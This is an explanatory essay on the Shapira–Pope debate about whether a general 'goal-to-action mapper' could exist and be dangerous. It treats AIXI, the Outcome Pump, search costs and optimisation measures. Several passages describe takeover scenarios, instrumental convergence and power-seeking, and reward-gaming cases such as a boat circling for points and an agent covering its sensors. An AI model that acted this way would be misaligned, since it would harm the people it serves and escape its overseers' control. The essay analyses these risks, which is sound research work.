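# Would a General Search from Goals to Actions Be Dangerous, and Could One Exist?

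## The disputed claim and the terms it uses

A goal-to-action mapper is a system that takes a goal and returns actions likely to achieve it. The phrase comes from Liron Shapira, a software entrepreneur who thinks that AI may well kill everyone. He used it in a live Twitter debate in October 2023 with Quintin Pope, then a fifth-year doctoral student at Oregon State University working on language-processing AI. Shapira argued that AI developers are about to stumble on such a system and do not know how to control one. Pope thought this poorly described how AI works now or is likely to work later. Doom Debates, the show that Shapira started in 2024, republished the recording, with a transcript, in March 2026 as *AI Alignment Is Solved?!* The title is close to Pope's view that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, was probably "basically solved" already.

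Shapira described his fear as a search problem. Someone supplies a goal, and the system must find actions that will achieve it "when you play causality forward". Once developers discover how to solve that problem in general, he said, "it's game over". When Pope complained that the description was too vague, Shapira pointed to two idealised systems. The first is the Outcome Pump, an imaginary device from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist whom Shapira calls his biggest influence. The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs, so if it is set for heads, a tossed coin comes up heads. The second is AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that learns everything it can from its evidence and then computes the action with the best predicted effect. No real computer could run AIXI, so Shapira asked Pope to imagine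 "some computable version of it".

Pope called AIXI a red herring. In his view, the capabilities of a learning system "very closely hew to the structure and the geometry of the data". If developers want an AI that writes moving poetry, they need data that separate moving poems from dull ones, or experiments in which the AI tries out poems and people react. Pope argued that in both cases people can at least partly read what counted as good. He used this argument against Shapira's scenario in which a future model proposes a DNA sequence, a human who cannot judge it approves, and the resulting organism kills everyone. Pope asked where the model's skill in bioengineering would have come from. Shapira also asked whether the AI that Pope expected by 2028 could copy a strawberry cell for cell. Pope said probably not, because there is little relevant data or theory.

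The claim that abilities follow data is less restrictive if "data" is defined broadly. Later in the debate, Pope counted the games that a program plays against itself as training data. By that definition, a system can produce its own data, so its abilities could follow its data without being limited to what people already know how to do.

### The machine-learning terms

Suppose a kitchen robot's task is to make coffee. Its policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) writes this as $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, g)$, the probability of action $a_t$ at time $t$ given the task $g$ and the history $h_t$ of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The definition doesn't specify how the robot chooses the action. It might forecast the results of several movements and compare them, or it might have learned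 to respond directly to the sight of an empty cup.

Here, a world model means the part of a system that predicts what would follow from an action, for example that tilting the jug by a certain amount would make the cup overflow. Zhu's definition is broader and includes any learned representation of an environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. An objective is the rule that a search or training process uses to score outcomes. Developers may train the robot with an objective that rewards full cups, but the finished robot does not necessarily contain or use that objective.

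Imitation learning trains a system to produce what the people or systems in its data produced. In the standard version, behaviour cloning, training adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to maximise

$$\sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g)$$

over recorded examples, which amounts to making the recorded actions as probable as possible. There is no reward in this formula, and Zhu notes that behaviour cloning has no explicit mechanism for improving on the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward,

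$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_g(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $r_g$ scores the action $a_t$ taken in state $s_t$ for its contribution to task $g$, and $T$ is the number of steps. The system tries things, and training makes actions more likely when they have led to reward. Some reinforcement learners acquire an explicit world model and test actions inside it. Others learn a policy straight from experience.

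Large language models get both kinds of training. They first learn to predict the next piece of text, which is a form of imitation, and developers then refine them, partly with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is based on people's judgements of the model's answers. Pope's optimism rested on RLHF and imitation of human demonstrations. Shapira agreed that RLHF works for a model like GPT-4, whose answers an expert can mark. In *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates?*, an interview from December 2023, he compared RLHF to a teacher and a student, and expected it to fail once the student makes better plans than the teacher can assess. The student would then learn to pass the test, regardless of what the teacher meant to teach.

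The training distribution is the range of situations and answers from which the training data came, and generalisation is performance on cases that were not in those data. A cloned policy learns from situations that its demonstrators got into, but in use it faces situations that its own actions bring about, which the data may not cover. If the coffee robot saw only tidy demonstrations and then spills the milk, it has few examples to go on, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from its training data. Zhu calls these compounding errors. The participants in the debate disagreed about how far reasoning can take a system beyond its data, though none denied that learned systems generalise to some extent. Shapira thought that a good enough reasoner could go well into "uncharted territory", and Pope thought that Shapira was greatly overestimating how far reasoning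 could take it.

### Four questions

The question "Could there be a goal-to-action mapper?" can be about whether such a program exists among all possible programs, whether training would reach it, whether it would beat the alternatives, or whether it would be dangerous. Evidence on one of these questions is often irrelevant to the others, and the debate went better when the two men discussed them one at a time.

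Shapira and Pope hardly differ on whether a general search from goals to actions could exist. Shapira asked whether the space of algorithms contains one that accepts any goal and returns actions good enough to outmanoeuvre the human race from inside a data centre. "Obviously it does," Pope answered. He thought that some arrangement of bits on the drives of a present-day data centre would probably do it. This concedes little, since the set of all possible programs also contains many that nobody will ever write. Pope added that even this program, as he imagined it, would not generalise as far from its data as Shapira supposed.

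He did dispute that training would produce such a system. He saw no way to create one with 2023 techniques, and said that developers would "definitely not" arrive at one by accident. Shapira believes that programs of this kind are in a "basin of attraction", meaning that a system anywhere close to being one tends to become more like one.

Pope also did not expect the mapper to be "particularly more capable than alternative approaches", even if developers ended up building it. Earlier he had suggested that moving towards it would probably make a system worse, though he said he was not confident of that. If other methods work as well, developers have little reason to pursue the mapper, but if they work much less well, competition will push somebody towards it even when most developers hold back.

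The remaining term is danger. Shapira thinks it follows almost directly from the ability, because of instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means, such as resources and staying in operation, serve many different goals. Pope replied that even if Shapira is right that competence in the world requires consequentialism (here, choosing actions for their predicted results, not the ethical theory), the training data would still determine what the AI used its consequentialism for, as he thinks they do for humans. He said that an AI that generalised better would extend the lessons of human feedback to more cases, which he considered good for alignment, but would also acquire more abilities that nobody expected, which he considered bad.

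Shapira asked Pope several times to grant the premise and say whether RLHF could control a true mapper, but he never got a full answer. Pope said that current methods would probably work on the superintelligences people are likely to build, at least well enough to avoid human extinction, but that he did not know exactly what system Shapira was describing.

### What a mapper does and how a search works

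Some of that difficulty lies in the definition. A mapper is whatever turns goals into effective actions, by any means. A goal-to-action search is one such means: the system generates possible actions, forecasts their results, scores them against the goal and chooses the best. A table that listed an effective action for every goal in every situation would be a perfect mapper, and looking up an entry involves no forecasting at all. (Somebody would have to fill in the table first, and perhaps only a search could do it. In that case there was a search in the table's history, though there is none in the table.)

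Shapira's own example supports the same point. In the December 2023 interview, Shapira called an outcome pump "a perfect goal-to-action mapper", but the outcome pump Yudkowsky described only resets time, without planning or understanding anything.

Yudkowsky has defended starting from behaviour. In the comments on his dialogue with Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, a reader proposed calling systems that are effective at achieving outcomes "outcome pumps" and systems built to select actions by their expected consequences "consequentialists". The reader asked whether a system must be a consequentialist to be an outcome pump. Yudkowsky asked the reader to forget about consequentialists and talk only about powerful outcome pumps. "Understand the work before understanding the engines," he wrote, arguing that nearly every key concept is already implicit in the work. Another commenter suspected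 that, in the history of physics, the concept of work had instead grown out of long thought about particular engines.

Yudkowsky's order makes some sense for the question of danger, because a machine that can bring about any outcome is hazardous in careless hands whatever is inside it. The order is much less useful for deciding whether training would produce such a machine. Training builds mechanisms, so the answer depends on which mechanisms it tends to build.

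A theorem gives some idea of how much one can infer from behaviour alone. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define an agent as a policy that maps a history and a goal to an action, and require only that it be competent. For every goal made up of at most $n$ successive sub-goals, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best that any policy could achieve. They proved that such a policy determines the probabilities with which the environment moves from one state to another. For a transition whose true probability is $P$, the error is at most

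$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When $P$ is one half, the choices of an agent that performs perfectly on goals of up to 51 sub-goals determine the probability to within 0.1. If the agent reaches only half the best possible success rate, the error bound rises to about 0.14. The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and inferring from its choices which alternative is more likely.

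So long-range competence implies a world model, in the sense that an observer could recover one from what the agent does, but it does not imply a search. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses the model to plan. They also proved that no such model can be recovered from an agent that only has to get its next step right. Their theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation and randomness. The wider idea, that a system which behaves like an agent probably has the structure of one, is still unproved. The research note *Agent structure problem* calls it a "pre-formal conjecture", meaning that researchers have not yet settled on a precise statement of it.

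### Where the debaters ended up

Shapira noticed the mismatch during the discussion. He said Pope was "very much inside the box", while he himself dealt in "properties of the black box". Pope more or less agreed, saying that he gave more weight to evidence about how current systems work, but this made little difference to the rest of the discussion. When Shapira urged him to look at what the systems achieve, from input to output, Pope answered that optimisation stops looking frightening once he thinks about mechanisms in detail, and added, "I think this is the general pattern of our discussion."

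Shapira's later wording also makes claims about a system's internal structure. In *Dr. Mike Israetel Returns to Debate*, a 2026 conversation with Israetel, an exercise scientist who expects AI to go well, Shapira describes an AI as a "goal engine" with separate steering, like a car. Shapira puts most of the intelligence in the engine and calls the part of ChatGPT that refuses improper requests "a relatively tiny module". But a system could behave exactly like a mapper and still have its aims and competence mixed together throughout, with no small part that could be changed to give it bad aims. Israetel objected similarly that ChatGPT can explain why it refuses, which suggested to him that the restraint is more than one guardrail.

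In the 2023 debate, Shapira put the probability of doom by 2040 at about 50%. Pope put the probability of doom at 4% but gave no date. These figures are rough, and two months later Shapira said his could also be read as "10 to 90". Pope also expected systems that deserve to be called superintelligence fairly soon, so different expectations about the pace of AI do not explain the gap.

In closing, Shapira said that his views had shifted slightly, but that Pope had not persuaded him about how humans got to the moon. He said that an explanation of why optimisation abilities would not keep generalising would persuade him most. Pope agreed with Shapira about which parts of his own case were weakest. He admitted that there was "some mysterious stuff going on" in how far logical reasoning can carry a system past its training data, but he still believed mostly what he had believed before.

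On 25 March 2026, the day Doom Debates re-released the recording, Shapira conceded in *Liron's 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC's Datacenter Ban* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, achieves many goals without the extreme behaviour he had feared. He still expected that behaviour from a later generation of AI, trained differently.

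## How a search from goals to actions works and what limits it

A goal-to-action search runs in a loop. Given a goal and a list of possible actions, it forecasts and scores the result of each, carries out the best one, observes what actually happened and begins again from the new situation. The choice at the centre of the loop is

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A}\; \mathbb{E}[U(o) \mid a] = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o).$$

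Here $A$ is the set of actions under consideration, and $a$ is one of them, which may be a single movement or a whole plan. The system's world model gives $P(o \mid a)$, the probability that $a$ leads to outcome $o$. The objective, $U(o)$, is a number for how well the outcome meets the goal. The average score, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is written $\mathbb{E}$, and $\arg\max$ gives the action with the highest average.

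Suppose a parcel must reach the next town by noon, so that $U$ is 1 if it arrives in time and 0 if it doesn't. A cyclist could take it over an old bridge and would be sure to arrive in time if the bridge is open, which has probability 0.60. A courier on the main road would arrive in time with probability 0.85. A truck could drive straight across a farmer's wheat, which would work with probability 0.90 but ruin the crop. Since $U$ is either 1 or 0, each plan's expected score equals its probability of success, and the search picks the truck. The ruined crop doesn't affect the choice because $U$ leaves it out, and much of the worry about dangerous planners starts from omissions like this one. If $U$ subtracted more than 0.05 for a ruined crop, the search would pick the courier.

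If the truck gets stuck at ten o'clock, its old score of 0.90 no longer matters. The search makes new forecasts, starting from a stuck truck and two remaining hours. The formula doesn't specify where $A$, $P$ and $U$ come from, so a real system has to get them from its programmers, learning or more search.

### The Outcome Pump and AIXI

The two idealised systems that Shapira named work quite differently from each other. The Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky's imaginary time machine, acts directly on the probabilities of outcomes. Its user assigns each outcome a reset probability $r(o)$, and time restarts until some outcome survives. The final probability of an outcome is therefore

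$$P'(o) = \frac{P(o)\,(1-r(o))}{\sum_{o'} P(o')\,(1-r(o'))}.$$

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a user sets the reset probability for a fair coin flip to 99% for heads and 1% for tails, which makes the odds 99 to 1 in favour of tails. To get as much money as possible from a cash machine, a user can make the reset probability fall as the payout rises, without knowing the largest payout available.

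The pump does no planning, so it can behave differently from a search even in the parcel example. Suppose the sender would have picked one of the three plans at random, and the pump resets time whenever the parcel is late. The truck then crosses the wheat in about 38% of the surviving histories (0.90 out of a total of 2.35), while a search would send the truck every time. The pump keeps any history that would have succeeded anyway, so it produces strange results mainly when ordinary events would hardly ever succeed or when the reset probabilities favour extremes.

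Even this device has a limit, since the time machine breaks down before it can produce an outcome that is too improbable. In 2024 Yudkowsky added a note that the example is about how complicated human values are, not about AI. The example therefore gives no evidence that anyone could build a search this powerful.

AIXI is at least a mathematical object. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, and Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a fuller account. The agent and its environment take turns. At step $k$ the agent takes an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept $x_k$, which contains an observation and a reward $r_k$. In slightly simplified notation, with $m$ as the last step, AIXI's action is

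$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q:\, q(a_{1:m}) = x_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the world, taking all the actions from step 1 to step $m$ as input and producing all the percepts. The condition under the last sum keeps only the programs that reproduce both everything the agent has seen so far and the imagined future. Each program has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight, and a program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. AIXI's weighting is a form of Occam's razor and comes from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction.

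The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. To their left, each $\sum$ averages over what the agent might perceive next, and each $\max$ selects the best action available to the agent at that step. (The weights do not add up to one, but rescaling them all would not change which action is best.) In terms of the loop, the programs are the world model, the rewards are the objective, and the nested maxima are the choice.

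AIXI has no input for the kind of goal Shapira wants to type in. Someone outside the system has to turn that goal into rewards, and Hutter expected people to do this.

Hutter argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), this is true in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments, when simpler environments count for more. AIXI can still do badly in any particular environment. Hutter gives an example with two possible worlds, in which the first move determines all later rewards. In one world, moving left brings a reward at every later step and moving right brings none. In the other, the rewards are reversed. An agent that does not know which world it is in cannot guarantee a good result, however much it computes.

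*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) raises two further problems. First, a program's length depends on the programming language, and some choices of language make the agent "dogmatic", so committed to a belief that it never runs the experiment that would refute it. Second, AIXI considers only computable environments but is not itself computable, so it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI, even though it is supposed to outmanoeuvre intelligent opponents.

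### Measuring optimisation in bits

Both idealisations are ways of getting unlikely results, and Yudkowsky has proposed a unit for that. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he starts from a ranking of all possible outcomes by preference. If $p$ is the share of outcomes at least as good as the one that the system achieved, its optimisation power is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

bits. Hitting a target that makes up a millionth of the possibilities takes about 20 bits. The measure applies to anything that steers events, whether or not there is a search inside, so it suits a definition of the mapper by its behaviour.

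The measured amount of optimisation depends heavily on what would have happened otherwise. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) represents this with a default distribution, for instance the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. If a parcel has one chance in a thousand of arriving by noon without the agent, getting it there by then takes about 10 bits of optimisation. If a courier comes every morning regardless, the same delivery takes less than a quarter of a bit.

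Readers of Yudkowsky's essay complained that the measure leaves out the number of attempts. One asked whether a method that climbs the only hill in a landscape is as powerful as one that finds the highest of many peaks, even if both reach equally rare heights. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a later discussion, one participant called the measure "of little practical use", and another replied that it already implicitly includes resources such as memory and computing time. Yudkowsky said that nobody could calculate the exact figure for the vast majority of real problems.

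Hitting a target of $b$ bits by blind guessing takes $2^b$ attempts on average, or about a million for 20 bits and about a trillion for 40. A system that hits a 40-bit target after a few thousand attempts must be exploiting some regularity in the problem.

### The cost of checking every plan

With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are $10^{20}$ plans, and a computer checking a billion plans a second would need over 3,000 years to check them all. Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times as fast can search only three steps further in the same time. If chance gives each action two possible outcomes, the number of branches grows to about $10^{26}$, and the same computer would need over three billion years.

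No computer can run AIXI, because evaluating its equation requires knowing what every possible program would output. Some programs run forever without producing another percept, and no general procedure can identify all of them. Hutter therefore designed a bounded version, AIXI$tl$, that considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ units of time per step. It first searches every possible proof up to a chosen length for proofs that a particular program never overestimates its expected reward. At each step, it runs all the programs that passed this check. Each outputs an action and an estimate of its expected reward, and AIXI$tl$ takes the action with the highest estimate.

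This takes time on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ per step, after a set-up period that Hutter expects to take far longer. Even for $l = 100$, enough for only about a dozen characters of text, there are around $10^{30}$ programs. A computer that finished a billion of them every second would need roughly 40 trillion years for one step.

AIXI$tl$ does at least as well as any program within its limits, judged by the programs' provable estimates of their performance. So if some program of that size outperforms people and can prove its estimates, AIXI$tl$ will match it, given enough time. But the guarantee means little if the programs it covers are poor. Hutter's first paper on AIXI$tl$, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, considers a time-bounded system that is sure to beat any brute-force chess player with a given amount of thinking time. It calls the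 system "practically useless" even without the factor of $2^l$, because brute-force players with a reasonable amount of time are very poor. Hutter thought AIXI$tl$ could be implemented directly only in "toy" environments at best. Researchers have since built cruder approximations, one of which learned to play a simple version of Pac-Man. In 2026, *From AGI to ASI* still described such algorithms as impractical, though in principle they improve with more computation and data.

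Search would still be difficult with a perfect world model. Hutter illustrates this with RSA, an encryption method whose public key is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can read the messages. The simple procedure of trying every possible divisor would find them, so AIXI, which has unlimited computing time, needs to learn almost nothing. An agent with limited computing time and the same information would need more preparation time than Hutter thought anyone could provide.

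Computer scientists have studied a simpler version of the problem called classical planning. The starting situation is known exactly, the effect of every action is certain, and the goal is a condition that must hold at the end. Deciding whether any plan exists is still PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and no limit on time. One reason is that plans can be enormously long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 64 discs, the shortest solution takes about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ moves.

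These results apply to the worst case, for planners that must handle every problem someone could write down. The Tower of Hanoi has a rule that a child can learn, even though with enough disks nobody could live long enough to carry it out. In another standard problem, rearranging stacks of blocks, finding the shortest plan is intractable in general. But a planner can put every misplaced block on the table and then build the new stacks, which never takes more than twice as many moves as necessary. A goal-to-action mapper only has to return actions that are likely to work, so it can often use a plan like this.

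People sometimes cite Wolpert and Macready's no-free-lunch theorems (1997) as proof that no general search can exist. If each of two closed boxes may or may not contain a prize, and all four combinations are equally likely, then opening one box gives no information about the other, so neither order of opening them is better. The theorems extend this to any finite set of options. Averaged over every possible way of assigning scores to the options, all search methods that never check the same option twice perform equally well. Hibbard (2008) proved a similar result for a finite version of an intelligence measure on which AIXI, by definition, gets the top score.

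But nearly all of those possible assignments have no pattern. They are like maps on which the height of one spot is unrelated to the height a metre away. Real landscapes, roads and machines are much more regular, and a method can work well on all of them while failing on random noise that it will never meet. AIXI is general in the same way, because it gives more weight to simple worlds. The theorems do show that any general search has to assume something about which worlds are likely, so a search that "works for any goal" does so only in worlds of a certain kind.

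### Forecast errors and hidden information

Even if a computer could check all $10^{20}$ plans, it would need accurate forecasts to choose a good one. If its world model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.95, and its errors are independent, it predicts all twenty steps correctly only 36% of the time. The coffee robot's errors compounded similarly, but these errors are in predictions, and the planner may not notice them until it acts.

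Checking more plans can make this worse. Suppose that 1,000 plans all have a true success rate of 50%, and that the forecasts vary around this rate with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest forecast will typically be about 82%, but that plan will still succeed only half the time. Because a search takes the plan with the highest score, it favors plans that its world model overrates, and a longer list of candidates contains larger overestimates.

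A planner can limit the damage from wrong predictions by observing the result of each step and replanning. It then needs to be right only about the next few steps, and about the rest in outline, which is how people manage long projects with poor foresight. Replanning doesn't help much when an early step is irreversible or when the plan has to work the first time. Shapira's takeover scenarios tend to be of this kind.

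Hidden information also limits planning. If thirty unknown facts could each be true or false, there are over a billion possible situations, and the planner has to choose actions that make sense given its uncertainty about which one is real. In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge reports that direct planning works extremely well in narrow, known domains such as board games, but much less well where there are very many possible actions, a lot of randomness, or facts the planner cannot see.

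Sometimes the best action is to find something out. The sender of the parcel could phone first and ask whether the bridge is open. If it is, the cyclist is certain to arrive, and if it isn't, the courier still has an 85% chance. Calling first therefore succeeds with probability

$$0.60 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.85 = 0.94,$$

which beats the truck's 0.90 and leaves the wheat standing. But a search will find this plan only if its list includes phone calls and its world model represents what the sender would learn from one.

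When no phone call is available, the agent has to experiment. In another of Hutter's examples, exactly one of a very large number of answers earns a reward, and nothing distinguishes it from the others. Any agent, including AIXI, may have to give every wrong answer first. With a lock that has a million combinations, this could mean 999,999 failures, and a better algorithm wouldn't help. Pope's doubts about copying a strawberry had a similar basis. In biology, though, a failed experiment usually reveals something about which one to try next. How much a good reasoner could learn from each experiment is an empirical question that Hutter's example doesn't answer.

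### Is such a machine impossible?

When Shapira proposed a computable version of AIXI as his model of superintelligence, Pope replied that building a system that worked this way would be either impossible in our universe or "massively more difficult" than scaling up deep learning. Pope is right that the systems Shapira named are impossible in our universe. The Outcome Pump needs a time machine, and AIXI is incomputable. AIXI$tl$ is computable, but it would have to search about $10^{301}$ programs to cover those that are 1,000 bits long, and the observable universe contains only about $10^{80}$ atoms. Pope later admitted that a suitable program probably exists, which is consistent with his earlier claim because nobody could find it by searching through so many alternatives.

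But few people who expect general planners think they will work by going through the alternatives. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022) that sceptics tend to picture search as "babble and prune", generating complete candidate plans and throwing out the bad ones. He agrees that this is usually very inefficient, but he defines general-purpose search by its input and output, as a process that takes a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that achieves it. This is close to Shapira's mapper, except that it leaves out gathering information, building a world model and carrying out the plan. It also doesn't have to solve every possible problem, which Wentworth says would be intractable almost by definition.

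His example is a trip to the grocery store. Somebody with a full calendar and a dozen shops nearby first looks for a free hour, because free time is scarcer than shops, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. Then they remember the frozen food and move the trip to the end of the day so that they can go straight home. Each of these steps rules out a huge number of complete trips without the person having to examine any of them individually.

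Subgoals can greatly shorten a search. If a planner knows what situation it must reach after ten of its twenty steps, it can solve the two halves separately. This leaves $2 \times 10^{10}$ partial plans, which the computer from before can check in 20 seconds. Even if it has to try 1,000 candidates for the halfway point, it finishes in under six hours, compared with over 3,000 years without the subgoal. This assumes that the halves do not interfere with each other, as they would if the first half spent money that the second half needed.

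Route-finding programs save work in another way, because many routes lead to the same place. There are astronomically many ways to drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, but a program only has to store the best route found so far to each junction. A*, a standard route-finding method, also uses a heuristic, a quick estimate that directs the search. Here it can use the straight-line distance to Seattle, which is never longer than the remaining drive. Suppose the program already has a route of about 1,135 miles up the coast. Salt Lake City is nearly 700 miles from Los Angeles by road and about 700 miles from Seattle in a straight line, so the program can drop every route through Salt Lake City without examining the roads beyond it.

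Heuristics are specialised. Straight-line distance, for example, helps with driving but is useless for moderating an online debate. Wentworth answers this objection to general search by arguing that there are general ways to produce heuristics, and that the best understood is relaxation. A planner ignores most of the constraints, solves the easier problem that remains, and uses that solution as a guide to the full problem. Ignoring the need for roads, for instance, reduces route-finding to straight-line distance. Since the late 1990s, some classical planners have derived their own heuristics automatically by assuming that actions never undo anything, so a van that drives to the next town is treated as still being at the depot too. This simplified problem is much easier to solve, and the length of its solution gives a rough idea of how far away the real goal is.

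Wentworth also points out that heuristics usually depend more on the environment than on the goal. Someone who is always short of time can start planning a holiday, a meeting or a workout by checking the calendar. Shortcuts that a system acquires for one goal would then help with many others, so the same search could serve a new goal without starting from nothing. He calls this retargetability. Subgoals depend on it too, because a search that accepts any destination can call itself to find a route to Sacramento as part of a route to Seattle.

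In the comments, Leon Lang asked whether guessing returns at the lower levels, since even a computer that lists open shops has to go through a database. Wentworth replied that guessing is fine for small subproblems, and that most of the work is breaking the large problem down into them. Lang also doubted that "relax the problem" is a clear instruction, because a planner must already understand a problem well to know which constraints it can safely ignore temporarily. Oliver Sourbut thought the definition too broad, since it could cover a formula that goes straight to the best answer without considering alternatives. There is no agreed boundary for what counts as search, and *Searching for Search*, an essay on how to detect search inside neural networks, says that "we don't even know what 'search' is".

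Lang's doubt about relaxation is the more serious one for Shapira. The classical planners generate their own heuristics, but only after a person has written down the possible actions and their exact effects. Route finders need a map. The person with the full calendar has spent years learning how shops, freezers and calendars work. Heuristics make search practical by drawing on knowledge of the environment, so a general planner would need such knowledge for the full range of its goals. Wentworth shows that much of this knowledge could be reused from one goal to the next, but not how easily a system could acquire it in a new environment. A weaker version of Pope's view that abilities follow data therefore still holds. A search can find plans that nobody has demonstrated, but to do so fast enough it must first get knowledge of the environment from some source.

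One source of that knowledge is deep learning. Millidge notes that modern planning systems nearly always combine search with learned guesses about which actions to consider and how promising a position is, as AlphaZero and MuZero do in board games. This weakens the second half of Pope's claim, which compared the difficulty of building a search with that of scaling up deep learning, as if developers had to choose. If a learned guess narrows ten options to two at every step, the $10^{20}$ plans shrink to about a million, which the same computer can check in a millisecond. But the guesses have to be very good. If only one action is right at each step, and it is among the two 99% of the time, the right 20-step plan is among the million 82% of the time.

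Language models can also be used in searches. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation. It lists "best-of-N" as a search method, in which a model produces several answers and a scoring rule selects one. Suppose a model solves a programming problem on 10% of its attempts, and a reliable test can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, there is an 88% chance that twenty of them include at least one correct solution. A better model needs fewer attempts, so progress in deep learning makes this kind of search more efficient. But that progress doesn't provide the test, and for most goals outside programming and mathematics, nobody has one that is nearly as reliable.

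## Why a search for effective plans can return harmful ones

A search that lacks a reliable test has to rank its plans with an unreliable one, and every extra plan it compares is another chance to find one that the test gets badly wrong. Suppose that one plan in a million is harmful but scores higher than any harmless plan. A search over $N$ independent plans will then return a harmful one with probability

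$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N.$$

This is about 0.1% for 1,000 plans, 63% for a million, and 99.995% for ten million. A single plan drawn at random from the same pool would carry a risk of one in a million, however large the pool. The plans are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes only from picking the highest score.

This route to harm depends on the search happening to find a flaw in its objective. Instrumental convergence does not depend on a rare flaw, because it concerns means that serve many different goals. Pope accepts much of the argument about flawed objectives, while philosophers still disagree about instrumental convergence.

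### Selection against a flawed objective

Some searching is worthwhile even with a flawed objective. Suppose the objective scores harmless plans correctly, and their worth follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Suppose also that a harmful plan is worth −1,000.

| Plans compared | Chance of a harmful result | Average worth of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 1.5 |
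| 300 | 0.03% | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 1% | −6 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | −630 |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | −1,000 |

The result improves until the search compares about 300 plans, then quickly gets worse. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever the mistakes that earn the highest scores are rare and harmful.

This is an extreme case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The score in the example is wrong for only one plan in a million, so a random check of a few thousand plans would probably miss the errors, but a search for high scores selects exactly those plans.

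The optimiser's curse is milder and needs no harmful plans. It is the tendency of the top-rated option to disappoint, as with the 1,000 equally good plans whose best forecast was 82%. If a plan's score is its true worth plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves centred on zero with variances $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$, the expected worth of a plan with score $s$ is

$$s \cdot \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}.$$

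When the variances are equal, half of a high score reflects the plan's real value and the rest is error. The winning plan is worse than it looked, but a longer search still finds better plans on average. Whether the search returns a disappointing plan or a disastrous one depends on how large the largest errors are and whether the plans with those errors tend to be harmful.

Effective plans often cause harm when the objective leaves something out, like the farmer's wheat in the parcel example. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes a larger example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials.

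Small versions of this have happened. *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk (Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, 2024), describes a system that earned points in a boat-racing game and learned to collect them by steering in circles instead of finishing the race. Another agent, which lost reward for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head. In these cases, the training process searched by trying many policies and keeping what scored well. The finished agent may not have searched at all, so Goodhart effects can appear in systems without a planner.

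Pope agrees that a real-world planner would have this problem. When Shapira suggested that Pope wasn't afraid of chess programs because they only take an argmax, Pope answered, "No, it's scary because it is argmax." He said a general planner built like a chess program might consider something like $10^{20}$ paths through physical reality, and would need a test that perfectly separated the paths that help people from the ones that exploit them. If one path in a million were harmful, $10^{14}$ would be harmful. To keep the chance of missing any below 1%, the test could overlook no more than one harmful path in $10^{16}$.

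Alex Turner, an AI researcher, expressed a similar view on the podcast AXRP (2021). He thought very few objectives would be safe for an AI to maximise if it considered every outcome it could bring about. Pope is still optimistic because he thinks developers are moving away from such planners, towards policies that imitate what has worked before.

The arithmetic shows how risk grows with search, but it doesn't measure the risk for any real system. Plans from one source tend to resemble each other, so ten million plans may contain far fewer than ten million independent chances to go wrong. If a system learned from ordinary human examples to propose plans, perhaps only one in a trillion would be harmful, and a search over ten million would find one 0.001% of the time. On the other hand, a search that repeatedly modifies its best plan to raise the score can lead directly to a flaw.

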